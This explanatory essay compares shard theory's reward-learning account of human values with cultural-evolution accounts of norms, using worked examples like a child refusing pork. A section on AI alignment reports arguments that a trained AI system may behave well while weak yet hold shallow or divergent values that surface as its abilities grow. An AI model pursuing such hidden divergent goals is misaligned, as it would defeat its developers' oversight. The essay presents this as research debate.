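# Do human values come from reward learning or from culture? Shard theory, cultural evolution and what each predicts for trained AI systems

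## The question and the terms it needs

Theories of value formation try to explain how people come to want some things and refuse others. For example, an adult raised in an observant Muslim or Jewish family might refuse pork even in a foreign city where nobody from home would know, and might find its smell unpleasant. Babies don't have this value, and many people with the same taste buds eat pork. The person must therefore have acquired it while growing up, and two lines of research give different accounts of how.

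One is shard theory, which the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. In their view, values form within a single lifetime, through events that trigger the brain's inborn reward circuitry. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers the reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has what Pope and Turner call a shard, a set of influences on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, here when friends are around. The pork case would work in much the same way. A child reaches for a sausage at a party and sees that her mother is disappointed. At the next party she declines and gets a hug for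 it. The thoughts that led her to decline grow stronger, until they come up automatically whenever pork is on the table.

The other is the study of cultural evolution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) traces to work in the 1970s and early 1980s by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman and by Boyd and Richerson. This approach emphasizes that the ban on pork is far older than anyone who keeps it. The child gets it roughly the way she gets her language, from people who got it from others before them. Over many generations, some rules spread and others die out. To learn why this child refuses pork but not beef, one would look at the history of her community, because her own pleasant and unpleasant meals would explain very little.

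### Learning from reward, from prediction and from other people

Reward, in the technical sense, is a number attached to a moment, which measures how well things are going for the learner. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses tic-tac-toe: a point for a win, nothing for a draw, minus a point for a loss. In an animal the nearest counterpart is the response of certain brain circuits to things like sugar or pain. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving one's choices with the help of such signals. In a common version the learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and corrects the estimate after acting. The rule that Aronowitz gives, Q-learning, comes to this:

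new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the learner updates its estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward the learner received, plus the future reward it now expects, minus what it had expected before. Suppose the child begins with an estimate of 0 for declining the sausage, a hug is worth 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 0. The estimate is 0.1 after one hug, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three. The increases shrink because the prediction error falls as the child comes to expect the hug. One can use this model without believing that a brain does exactly this calculation, though Aronowitz regards reinforcement learning as the most plausible current model of what underlies motivated behaviour.

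Self-supervised learning needs no reward. The learner predicts what comes next, such as a word or a sight, compares the prediction with what actually came, and corrects itself. A child who has heard "we don't eat pork" fifty times can finish the sentence, whether or not anyone praised her for it. But a learner can predict a rule without living by it, and working out what more living by it requires is one of the harder problems in this area.

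Gradient descent is the usual way to make such corrections in an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The training software measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats. The procedure works the same way whatever the source of the error. Developers of large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, first use gradient descent to train a network to predict a large body of text (pretraining), and later to train it on chosen examples or by reward (post-training).

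Cultural transmission is the passing of beliefs, practices and norms between people by observation, teaching or language. The line between it and individual learning is blurry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joseph Henrich, a leading theorist of cultural evolution, who counts learning as social if other people influence it, and as individual if it comes from observing or dealing with the environment directly. Henrich accepts that plenty of learning is both. For example, a child who explores the fridge alone is learning directly from her environment, but her parents influence what she learns, because she finds no ham if they never bought any.

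A norm is a shared rule about what people should or should not do, which they maintain by following it, commenting on breaches and enforcing it. People also copy behaviour that no norm requires. For someone who moves to a country with unfamiliar plants, eating what the locals eat is an easy way to avoid poison. Theorists of cultural evolution think people have several biases of this kind about whom and what to copy. Eating like the locals is only a habit at first, and it becomes a norm once the neighbours disapprove of people who eat differently.

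### Why AI researchers care

Much of this debate takes place among people who work on the alignment problem. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, defines this as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Developers cannot write the values they want directly into a neural network. They train it, which gives it some set of dispositions. It would help to know of other cases in which an outside process shaped a mind, and how closely the mind matched what the process selected for.

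An old argument uses human evolution as its example. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from the fact that natural selection favoured genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry). No ancestral brain could represent that criterion, so selection instead produced brains with reward signals for things that accompanied reproduction at the time, such as fatty food, sex and strong alliances. When humans later became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get more of those things, and one result was contraception. Yudkowsky wrote that the criterion had broken up into "a thousand shards of desire", fifteen years before shard theory.

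*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) applies this to machines. An AI system may behave well while it is weak, as apes ate and mated in ways that served their genes, but that good behaviour may prove shallow when its abilities leap forward. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case at length in their 2025 book, and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it rests on an analogy to human evolution. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that developers can train only on outward measures such as human approval, and may get a system whose real preference is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

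Pope (2022) argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that this is the wrong comparison. Evolution adjusted genes rather than anyone's values. The genes specified a learning process and some reward circuitry, which produced a particular person's values in a particular environment. Anyone who knows the learning process, the circuitry and the environment gains nothing more from knowing the evolutionary history. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, much as learning directly adjusts a brain. Pope therefore thinks we should study how a person's values relate to their rewards and upbringing. AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as being about what AI training and learning within a lifetime have in common.

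The reply also explains why evolution did not make humans value genetic fitness. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about genetic fitness can never come to value it. No ancestral human had the concept, so selection had no variation to act on. Children form concepts of dogs and lollipops early, so they can come to value them. Pope observes that someone who grew up fond of dogs is unlikely to want a future without dogs, however powerful that person becomes.

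Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how training targets relate to learned values: 60% for human learning, 4% for evolution and 36% for everything else, including machine learning. A later note to the essay says the weights had shifted "quite a lot" towards results from machine learning.

The reply seriously weakens contraception as evidence. Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that each person learns afresh, so an ancient forager and a modern user of contraception are two separate training runs, rather than one system trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. But part of the old argument survives, because Pope agrees that people do not end up maximising the reward that trained them. For example, most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless reward but killed someone they love. Both sides therefore expect a gap between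 the training signal and the resulting values, but they disagree about how large and how predictable it is.

A different objection is that humans did not miss the target. In the forum dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell argues that humanity is a huge success by evolution's standard because it outnumbers a typical great ape species by more than ten thousand to one. The other participant answers that individuals knowingly pass up easy chances to spread their genes (for example, few men are keen to donate sperm), and ends up doubting that evolution has a goal.

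### Where culture comes in

Culture complicates both comparisons. Pope gives it a large part in human history, as the channel through which each generation passes on some of what it learned. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, so even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns is passed on, culture still moves some 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. That calculation concerns knowledge and skill, but culture also transmits values, and Pope's scheme groups it under "environment" with physical conditions such as the weather.

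Kulveit (2023), in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that culture is more than a wider channel for passing on what individuals learn. Other animals already pass on much of what they learn, by imitation among other means. On this view, humans added a second evolutionary search, in which ideas and practices compete and spread across many brains at once. Kulveit accepts that genetic evolution relates to brains somewhat as a training process relates to the system it trains, but holds that cultural evolution relates to brains very differently, and that nobody understands this second relation well enough to draw firm lessons for AI.

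If Kulveit is right, people may hold values that neither their genes nor their private experience would have produced. The ban on pork looks like an example. There is no gene for it, and a child who tried every kind of meat would not arrive at it. Such a rule also need not help the people who keep it have more children. Theorists of cultural evolution generally hold that the capacity to learn from others benefited our ancestors overall, which can be true even if many particular lessons did not. Even contraception is a less clear example than it seemed, since what people think about birth control and family size depends partly on their religion and their neighbours.

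Some researchers draw a lesson for AI from human societies. *Alignment is social* (2025), a conference talk, describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. Voudouris and colleagues note that the social norms and institutions that constrain people still do not constrain today's AI systems.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

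The question "Where does this value come from?" can be about the learning mechanism, meaning the process that installs the value in the learner, such as reinforcement, prediction or copying. It can also be about the source of content, meaning whatever determines which value the learner ends up with: the genome, private experience or the surrounding culture.

The child at the party shows that how a value is learned and where its content comes from are separate questions. Her mother's hug strengthened the thought of declining, so the mechanism was reinforcement, as shard theory says. But her mother hugged her for refusing pork because she follows a rule that is many centuries old, so the content came from culture. In a devout Hindu family, the same child, with the same reward circuitry, would learn from similar hugs to refuse beef. A man who can't face oysters after one made him ill may well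 have learned through the same mechanism, but the content came from his own experience. If the girl had instead copied her older brother, and nobody had ever praised or scolded her over food, the content would still be cultural, but the mechanism would not be reinforcement.

Shard theory and cultural-evolution accounts disagree less than they appear to, because shard theory is mainly about how people acquire values and cultural-evolution accounts are mainly about which values they acquire. They conflict only when one makes a strong claim about the other's subject, such as that a person's own history of rewards settles what that person values, with culture playing no real part, or that people take up norms by copying alone, without reward. A case like that of the girl who copied her brother could decide between these claims, provided we can be sure that she got no reward. That is hard to establish,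 because her brother's grin, or just the feeling of being like him, might count as one.

### Two senses of "value"

Pope and Turner use "value" broadly, for any influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Wanting a donut when passing a bakery counts, and so does wanting to help a friend. In everyday speech and most moral philosophy, the word has a narrower sense, an ideal that a person endorses on reflection and would be ashamed to betray. If someone refuses pork both because the smell disgusts them and because they are committed to religious law, the disgust is a value only in the broad sense, but the commitment is a value in both.

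The two definitions can also lead to different conclusions. Aronowitz describes a woman called Masha who grew up in a religious Jewish household, became an atheist and now rejects the rule that keeps meat and dairy apart. When she plans her lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still divides her days at sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha continues to value parts of her old life, because those values remain in how she sorts her options. Someone who asks "meat or dairy?" may well choose a different dinner from someone who asks "spicy or not?". Aronowitz's verdict seems right by the broad definition, but if values are endorsed ideals, Masha has given up her old ones.

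The chosen sense of "value" biases the comparison between reward learning and culture. If every passing want counts as a value, most values will concern food, rest, comfort and company, which reward learning explains easily. If only endorsed ideals count, such as chastity, honesty or keeping the Sabbath, people will have learned nearly all of them from other people's words, and culture will look like the obvious answer. The method of study also biases the comparison. A questionnaire mostly records what people endorse, so it would describe Masha as a secular woman with no dietary rules. An experimenter who watched her order lunch for a month might conclude otherwise.

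## How shard theory says reward builds values

Pope and Turner use "value" broadly enough that they can begin with one a baby could have, a liking for juice. According to CHAI, they start from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory that the brain is constantly predicting its next input. From these they draw three assumptions about the brain that they consider fairly mainstream.

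### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most perception, language and planning, is close to random at a fine scale at birth. They take this idea from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Genes lay out the cortex's regions and the main routes between them, but the connections between neighbouring neurons within a region start out more or less haphazard, and experience has to shape them. Genes can still affect how well the cortex learns without supplying knowledge. Similarly, an engineer sets up an artificial network with random numbers, and the range she draws them from affects how well the network learns, but the numbers contain no knowledge of cats or trees.

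Shard theory also assumes that the brain does self-supervised learning, predicting everything from whether a cell in the visual cortex will detect an edge to whether the man across the road will turn out to be Bill. Over time this produces a world model, an internal picture of what is where and what leads to what.

Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. The genome specifies circuits in the brainstem and midbrain that produce primary reward, for example when a hungry baby tastes sugar. Credit assignment determines which earlier thoughts the reward strengthens, and those thoughts then arise more readily in similar contexts. "Context" means the signals that reach a circuit from the rest of the brain. These include memories and hunger as well as sights and sounds, so a vivid memory of a bakery can set off some of the same thoughts as the bakery itself.

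The evidence for reinforcement is the strongest of these. In *Where does value come from?*, the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield write that reinforcement learning accounts for a wide range of habits and goal-directed behaviour in humans and other animals, and for the brain signals that accompany rewards. But they also point out a gap, which they call the reward paradox. An animal's brain has to create reward from sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of a hug, because nature doesn't award points as a video game does. Pope and Turner answer that the genome specifies how the brain does this. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger and fatigue, so how far the answer extends depends on what else the genome can specify.

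### From a reflex to a plan

Suppose an inborn circuit produces reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the body needs food. A baby flails about, happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and gets some in her mouth. The reward strengthens whatever was going on in her brain just before. After several such accidents, her arm moves towards a pouch by reflex if one is in the middle of her view. She doesn't have a world model yet, so she behaves the same way whether or not there is a pouch behind her.

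Later, when she has a rough sense of the room, she registers that the pouch is behind her and happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, the old reflex fires, and she drinks. Credit assignment now strengthens turning round as well as grabbing, specifically for situations where her world model places juice behind her. Her liking for juice is now tied to what she believes about the room as well as to what she can see.

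Planning develops through the same process. Self-supervised learning has taught the baby's brain to predict what each movement will bring into view. If a thought like "this movement will show me the pouch" often comes shortly before juice, reward strengthens the habit of checking such predictions before moving. By then she has other shards, perhaps for her mother's company or a favourite toy, and they can favour different movements. A baby who kept turning from the juice to her mother and back would get neither, so reward tends to strengthen sticking with one goal long enough to reach it. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans, but they estimate that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does.

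Reinforcement-learning researchers have a standard way to calculate how credit moves back from the juice to the steps before it, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward received on the way there, and δ is the reward prediction error. This is the same error as in the Q-learning rule, except that the estimates are for situations rather than actions. After each step, the learner adds α × δ to V(s). In this example, the learning rate α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, a drink gives a reward of 1, and all estimates start at 0. The drink ends the episode, so the learner expects no reward after it.

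| Trial | Step | δ | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pouch in sight → pouch in hand | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | "in sight" stays at 0 |
| 1 | pouch in hand → drink | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | "in hand" rises to 0.5 |
| 2 | pouch in sight → pouch in hand | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | "in sight" rises to 0.225 |
| 2 | pouch in hand → drink | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | "in hand" rises to 0.75 |

On the first trial, only "pouch in hand" gains value, because it comes right before the juice. On the second, "pouch in sight" gains value before the baby has tasted anything, because it leads to having the pouch in hand, which she now expects to go well. With enough repetition, the estimates approach 1 for "pouch in hand" and 0.9 for "pouch in sight". If the same error also strengthens whatever movement she has just made, she becomes more likely to reach for the pouch.

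Pope and Turner don't claim that the brain uses this rule, or commit to any exact algorithm. They suspect only that the brain's basic algorithm is fairly crude and that people build smarter methods on top of it. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from a research group called Team Shard, suggests a much cruder rule, in which the brain strengthens everything it was doing in the last thirty seconds that it wasn't doing just before that. This would strengthen plenty of irrelevant things, such as a twitch of the foot. But over many trials, the brain should strengthen reaching more, because reaching reliably comes before juice and a twitch doesn't.

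The overview also describes a problem that its author says might falsify the theory. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and they may learn from a mistake long after making it, when nothing is rewarding or punishing them. But a simple circuit deep in the brain has no access to an adult's understanding of what went wrong, so it should assign credit as badly in adulthood as in infancy.

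### Why the shard is about juice

Pope and Turner argue that the baby ends up wanting juice rather than reward itself, even though reward did the training. Reward strengthens the thoughts that helped her get it, and those were about pouches and turning round. None were about setting off her sugar circuit, because she doesn't know she has one, just as ancient humans didn't know about genetic fitness.

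Suppose she learns about the circuit as an adult, and a surgeon offers to put a wire in her brain that would fire it all day. Her world model predicts that she would then drink less juice, so her juice shard counts against the operation. Pope and Turner think this is one reason most people don't want such a wire. Similarly, they think most of us would refuse a pill that made us ten per cent more comfortable with murder because we judge the pill by the values we have now.

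The argument depends on what the baby can think about. She can notice a sweet taste, so she might come to want sweetness, or pleasant feelings in general. Pope and Turner accept that shards for pleasure can form, though they think even self-described hedonists care about other things. So reward learning could produce someone who seeks reward above all, but it doesn't have to.

In shard theory, past rewards build a shard, which then influences decisions whether or not the person expects more reward. This makes a shard different from the estimates in the table, which predict reward. For example, someone who loses her sense of taste may know that cake will be bland and still reach for a slice at a party. The craving would fade only after a number of disappointing slices.

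People do behave like this at times, but some motivation changes much faster than slow relearning would allow. Juechems and Summerfield note that how quickly animals approach food depends on how hungry they are, and that this adapts at once, regardless of earlier training. Shard theory could treat hunger as part of the context, but salt is harder to explain. Rats deprived of salt will approach a signal for extremely salty water even if they never enjoyed that water before, so there were no past rewards from which a salt shard could form. Mother rats start caring for their first litter as soon as it is born, after hormones have changed their brains. Such cases are a problem for a version of shard theory in which reward and prediction explain all motivation, because they suggest that bodily states can sometimes create a motive directly.

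### Friends, strangers and authority

Juice is an easy case because an inborn response to sugar is plausible. For social values, Pope and Turner suggest that the genome might specify a crude smile detector, along with a tendency to look at things with large eyes. Someone who cheers up a child, or helps a lost one find her parents at a fair, would then get a reward when the child smiles, and would come to care about children's happiness and safety. Pope and Turner say they don't really understand yet how the brain penalises someone for sending an embarrassing text message while drunk.

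Pope and Turner use the same idea to explain why kindness depends on distance. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, someone walks past a child drowning in a pond and could save her at the cost of a pair of shoes. Most people would probably wade in, yet few of them donate the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that most of the rewards for helping children came face to face, so the shard is strongest when the child is in view. Knowing that a child exists activates it less, and the thought that people are suffering somewhere activates it less again. This would also explain why people don't offer a thousand times as much to protect a thousand children as to protect one, since few people have ever had the reward of making a thousand children smile at once.

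Shard theory explains Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began at Yale in 1961, in a similar way. An experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the best-known version, about two thirds of them went on to the highest level. Far fewer did so when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. Children get rewards for obeying parents and teachers who are in the room with them, so an obedience shard should be strongest when an official-looking person is present.

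All of these explanations came after the facts. Pope and Turner call them retrodictions, and say they couldn't have worked out Milgram's obedience rate in advance. A retrodiction can still be good evidence if rival theories would have predicted something else, but here they wouldn't have. Our ancestors could only help people they could reach, so an evolutionary psychologist would also expect us to care more about nearby children. So would someone who thinks we follow the norms of our society, since people tend to blame a man who walks past a drowning child much more than one who never gives to charity.

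To show that their theory rules some things out, Pope and Turner invent the claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. They argue that no history of rewards would produce this shard, so we should expect the claim to be false, as it is. But such a history is easy to make up. For example, most children might first see tall flowers in gardens where adults tell them to keep quiet and not touch anything. If people really were timid among sunflowers, somebody would probably have suggested this explanation. Such explanations are hard to rule out because nobody has a record of any person's rewards, or a full list of what the reward circuits respond to. Defenders of the theory concede that it rules out few values. They think the best way to refute it is to disprove its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning.

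Better tests seem possible. Many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both sums were a year away. Pope and Turner suspect that immediate and distant offers activate different shards, though they admit that they have no satisfying account of why. If they are right, the preference for money today should be weaker in people who grew up with adults who kept their promises, because waiting got them what they were promised. Likewise, a child who often saw the happy faces of distant people she had helped, perhaps over video calls, should grow up caring more than most about strangers abroad. Either prediction could turn out to be false, so testing them would be more informative than another explanation of Milgram. Pope and Turner themselves report a pigeon experiment that seems to conflict with their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist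 with something because of what one has already put into it.

### Goals that hold across contexts

Context explains less of the behavior of people who pursue the same goal everywhere. Things that have paid off before tend to draw a person's attention, as the juice pouch draws the baby's, and shard theory describes this well. But people also direct their attention according to a goal, like a student who makes herself listen to a dull lecture, and neuroscientists think partly separate brain networks control these two kinds of attention. A woman on a diet may start to reach for the juice, remember the diet and take water. She may then recall hearing that diets are bad for mental health, and have the juice after all. The thoughts that change her choice came from what other people told her, and they can occur to her wherever she is.

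Shard theory can partly explain self-control. Pope and Turner point out that people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket because they know what they would do there. On their account, shards that can plan ahead keep the person out of the situation that would activate the shard for sweets. This explanation is sensible, but it assumes a general goal such as staying healthy, and the juice example doesn't explain where such a broad goal comes from.

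Juechems and Summerfield make value depend on circumstances in a different way. They observe that a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. One can treat hunger as part of the situation, but it is harder to treat a moral conviction that way. They propose that people have setpoints, desired levels like the temperature set on a thermostat, and that an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the person closer to them. Suppose someone is three units short of food and three short of water. Her distance from the goal is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. One unit of each would reduce it by 1.41, while two units of food would reduce it by only 1.08, so she prefers the mixture. Once she has had enough of both, neither is rewarding, even though she has learned nothing new.

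They suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability, physical health and moral worth. This fits the vegetarian better than a collection of rewarded habits does, because her conviction lowers the value of every hamburger, including kinds she has never seen. But if people learn their setpoints for moral worth, something other than the mathematics must determine where those setpoints lie, since the mathematics is the same for a vegetarian and a butcher.

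### What genes can specify

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that people are unlikely to be born with a fear of death or a desire for status, even if they are born with a circuit for sugar. Suppose that engineers want an AI system to care about trees. Training will give the network some concept of a tree, but nobody can say beforehand which parts of the network will encode it, so the engineers can't write code before training that detects thoughts about trees and rewards them. Turner thinks the genome is in the same position with death. People learn what death is in a cortex that started out random, and the concept will probably involve different neurons in different people. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. Turner infers the same about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner and somebody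 else's higher status.

Sensory signals are different because nerves from the eye arrive at predictable places, so genes could well connect a detector for cute faces to them. Turner argues that concepts don't always end up in predictable places, even though people typically learn to see edges, then shapes, then people. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, so their concept of a person is presumably somewhere unusual. An inborn circuit attached to the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others just as sighted people do.

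The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this argument would rule out spines and retinas as well as inborn values, since the genome doesn't scan those either. A heart, for example, can evolve without the genome ever scanning a finished one. Genes produce slightly different hearts, the animals whose hearts work better leave more offspring, and over time a complex organ results.

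Pope answered that the difficulty is connecting inborn circuits to learned concepts. The optic nerve can grow from the eye to the brain because both develop in predictable places. A fear circuit can't connect to the concept of death in that way if experience determines whether and where the concept forms. This seems a good answer to the comparison with organs, but it doesn't refute Miller's other point, that genes can rely on regular features of the world. Lungs need the right gases around them to grow properly, but it would be odd to conclude that they learn their structure from the air. If nearly all children encounter parents, rivals and dangerous heights, then genes that merely bias their learning could give nearly all of them similar values. Pope agrees that genes matter, and guesses that they account for about half of the variation in people's values.

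Some defenders also argue that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, since it has about three billion base pairs and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. But a short program can generate a long and orderly output, so the genome could still encode quite elaborate inborn circuitry. Pope and Turner call the reward circuitry crude, but Byrnes would not. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes.

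Readers who discussed Turner's essay proposed several ways genes might overcome the problem. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays close to it. This inborn detector is very rough, but what it detects is nearly always a parent, so the chick learns to recognise and follow its parents. If a human gets there first, the chick follows the human. Fear of snakes may work similarly. More recent research suggests that we are born quick to notice snake-like shapes, which gives us more chances to learn to fear them. Psychologists had previously thought the fear itself was inborn. Pope accepts that genes can influence values by such indirect routes, because these routes all begin with the senses.

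A more serious challenge comes from the systems for regulating hunger, danger and mating, which animals had long before they had a cortex. The cortex receives signals from these older systems and learns to predict them. As a result, just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon is enough to set off the bodily fear response. The learned concept is now connected to an inborn circuit, although no gene specified where the concept would be. A later reviewer called several of Turner's claims confused for this reason. Turner agreed that the essay should have said more about these connections, but doubted that anyone had evidence of genes reaching abstract concepts like death.

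Turner's essay first put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 4%, then 8%, then 3%. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30%, because AI researchers had found a way to confine what a network learns to chosen parts of that network, and genes might conceivably do something similar in the cortex. The argument still makes it doubtful that anyone is born with a ready-made fear of death, but it is weaker than it looked in 2022.

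### What Pope and Turner leave out

Pope and Turner list several parts of value formation that they don't try to explain. People absorb values from the culture around them and imitate one another. They revise their moral views by thinking, sometimes without any outside reward. The list also includes learned reinforcers, such as money or good marks, which become rewarding because they have often accompanied other rewards.

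These omissions cover much of adult morality. When the girl learned to refuse pork, her mother's hug may have been a primary reward, but a teacher's "well done" probably wasn't, though the smile that came with it might have been. Much of her moral training therefore depended on learned reinforcers. The rule itself came from her culture. If she later reads an argument against eating any animals and becomes a vegetarian, she will have changed her values by reflection. Most of the rules an ordinary adult would defend, about lying, sex, property or worship, involve at least one of these processes. The 2022 essay's account works best for values such as fondness for particular people, distress at a child's distress and unease about defying someone in charge. These strongly influence behaviour, but people who share all of them can live by very different moral codes.

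Simple rewards may not fully explain even feelings that seem basic. Romantic jealousy is hard to derive from them, since it is unclear what inborn circuit would respond to a partner laughing at someone else's jokes. One speculative answer is that culture supplies the reaction first. Someone who has heard many stories about jealous lovers can predict how a jealous person would behave, so that reaction comes to mind when her own partner's attention strays. If she acts on it and her partner comes back to her side, reward can strengthen it. Culture would then help determine which reactions reward can strengthen.

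## How cultural-evolution accounts say norms supply values

The girl at the party got a hug for refusing pork because her mother already followed a rule about pork. Shard theory treats such rules as part of the child's environment. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich try to explain how a community comes to have its rules and why its members care about them. Roughly, they argue that people do things in different ways, and the ways learners copy more readily spread through the group. Neighbours may start to punish people who depart from these ways. Over centuries, groups with some norms outlast groups with others.

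### How a practice spreads

Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* gives the example of hunters whose arrows differ in length, by accident or through experiment. Certain lengths kill more game. Younger hunters copy whoever brings home the most meat, so the better lengths become more common, and nobody has to know why they work. The copying needn't be exact, since a learner who averages the arrow lengths of the three best hunters still inherits something from them. Unlike genes, which come from parents, a practice can also come from other elders or from friends, so it can spread within a single generation.

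Boyd and Richerson modelled when people do better by copying others than by learning from their own experience. Suppose farming works best in a wet environment and hunting and gathering in a dry one. Someone who relies on her own experience may take up farming in a dry place after a few rainy years. Copying the previous generation protects her from that mistake, but it will mislead her if she has just moved somewhere different. In the model, the best strategy shifts from mostly copying to learning for oneself as people move between environments more often.

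Copying can also preserve knowledge that no individual could work out alone. In 1860 a small party of explorers crossing Australia ran out of food, and Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant, pounded the seeds and baked their own bread. They still grew weaker, and some starved, because nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic without an elaborate preparation that they hadn't learned. Skipping steps that look pointless can therefore be dangerous, but a learner who faithfully copies every step will also copy some that really are pointless. If elders teach a child how to make a root safe to eat, and also teach her that pigs are unclean, she can't easily tell which lesson protects her health.

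### Whom and what people copy

Learners have a content bias if they pick up some information more readily because of what it is about. Vallinder gives kinship, reputation, and animals and plants as examples of such topics. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others respect and defer to. This is useful when skill is hard to judge, because other people have already tried to work out who is worth learning from. It also leads people to buy things because a celebrity endorses them.

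Conformist bias has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. If 60% of adults refuse pork, and a newcomer has a 60% chance of picking up the refusal, she is simply copying at random, and the share stays at 60%. She is a conformist only if her chance is higher than 60%. Boyd and Richerson wrote the rule like this:

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

In this formula, p is the share of people who follow the practice now, p′ is the share among the next set of learners, and D is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. The rule assumes that each learner observes three people chosen at random and copies them if all three do the same thing. If two of the three refuse pork, an unbiased learner refuses it with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one refuses, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* lists these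 probabilities, and averaging them over all the trios a learner might meet gives the formula.

With p = 0.6 and D = 0.3, the new share is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.614, a rise of 1.4 percentage points. Each rise makes the majority larger and, at first, the next rise bigger. The share is about 83% after ten rounds and above 90% after thirteen. Below one half, 2p − 1 is negative and the practice declines. From 0.4, it falls to 0.386 after one round and to about 17% after ten. At exactly one half, the share stays the same. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a slightly different formula and also finds that even weak conformity eventually makes the more common practice universal.

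Two villages whose people learn in exactly the same way will end up with opposite customs if 40% of people avoid pork at the start in one and 60% do in the other. The outcome doesn't depend on whether pork tastes good, makes people ill or offends God. This is the clearest way a community's history, rather than anyone's own experience, can determine what a child does.

The rule is only a rough description of real people. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that the rule can't produce a very sharp switch around one half, although experiments show that people can be surprisingly good at spotting a narrow majority. The rule also can't explain how a practice starts, because conformity works against anything rare. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* argues that we can't infer the psychology of the people who adopted a custom from how the custom spread.

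### Why costly norms last

Many norms require people to give something up, such as a good meal or a day spent digging the village well. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, review models in which reputation or punishment keeps such norms going. Suppose a norm bans pork. A pork dinner is worth 2 to a family, but they would lose help worth 5 if their neighbours found out, so they do better by keeping the ban. They would also do better by keeping a ban on beef or blue hats, whether or not it benefited anyone, as long as they gave up less by obeying than they would lose by disobeying.

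Different groups can therefore settle on very different norms, including harmful ones. Chudek and Henrich's examples include a form of cannibalism that spread disease and the deliberate reshaping of infants' skulls.

Punishing people is itself a burden, though, and a family that keeps the ban but never scolds anyone still gets the benefits. One of several proposed solutions is that once nearly everyone punishes offenders, those who don't are only slightly better off, so even a weak tendency to conform can keep punishment common. Another is a shared fund that pays for punishment, as taxes pay for a police force, including the punishment of people who don't contribute.

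If punishment can sustain almost any norm, something else has to explain why so many norms support cooperation. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's answer is cultural group selection. Some groups have norms that help them win wars, raise more children or attract migrants, and other groups copy the successful ones. Migration makes genetic differences between groups hard to maintain, but cultural differences can last because migrants often adopt local customs. Chudek and Henrich cite evidence that groups differ much more in culture than in genes. A general human instinct to cooperate also wouldn't explain their observation that some societies cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others with the same surroundings and technology cooperate only in house-building and rituals.

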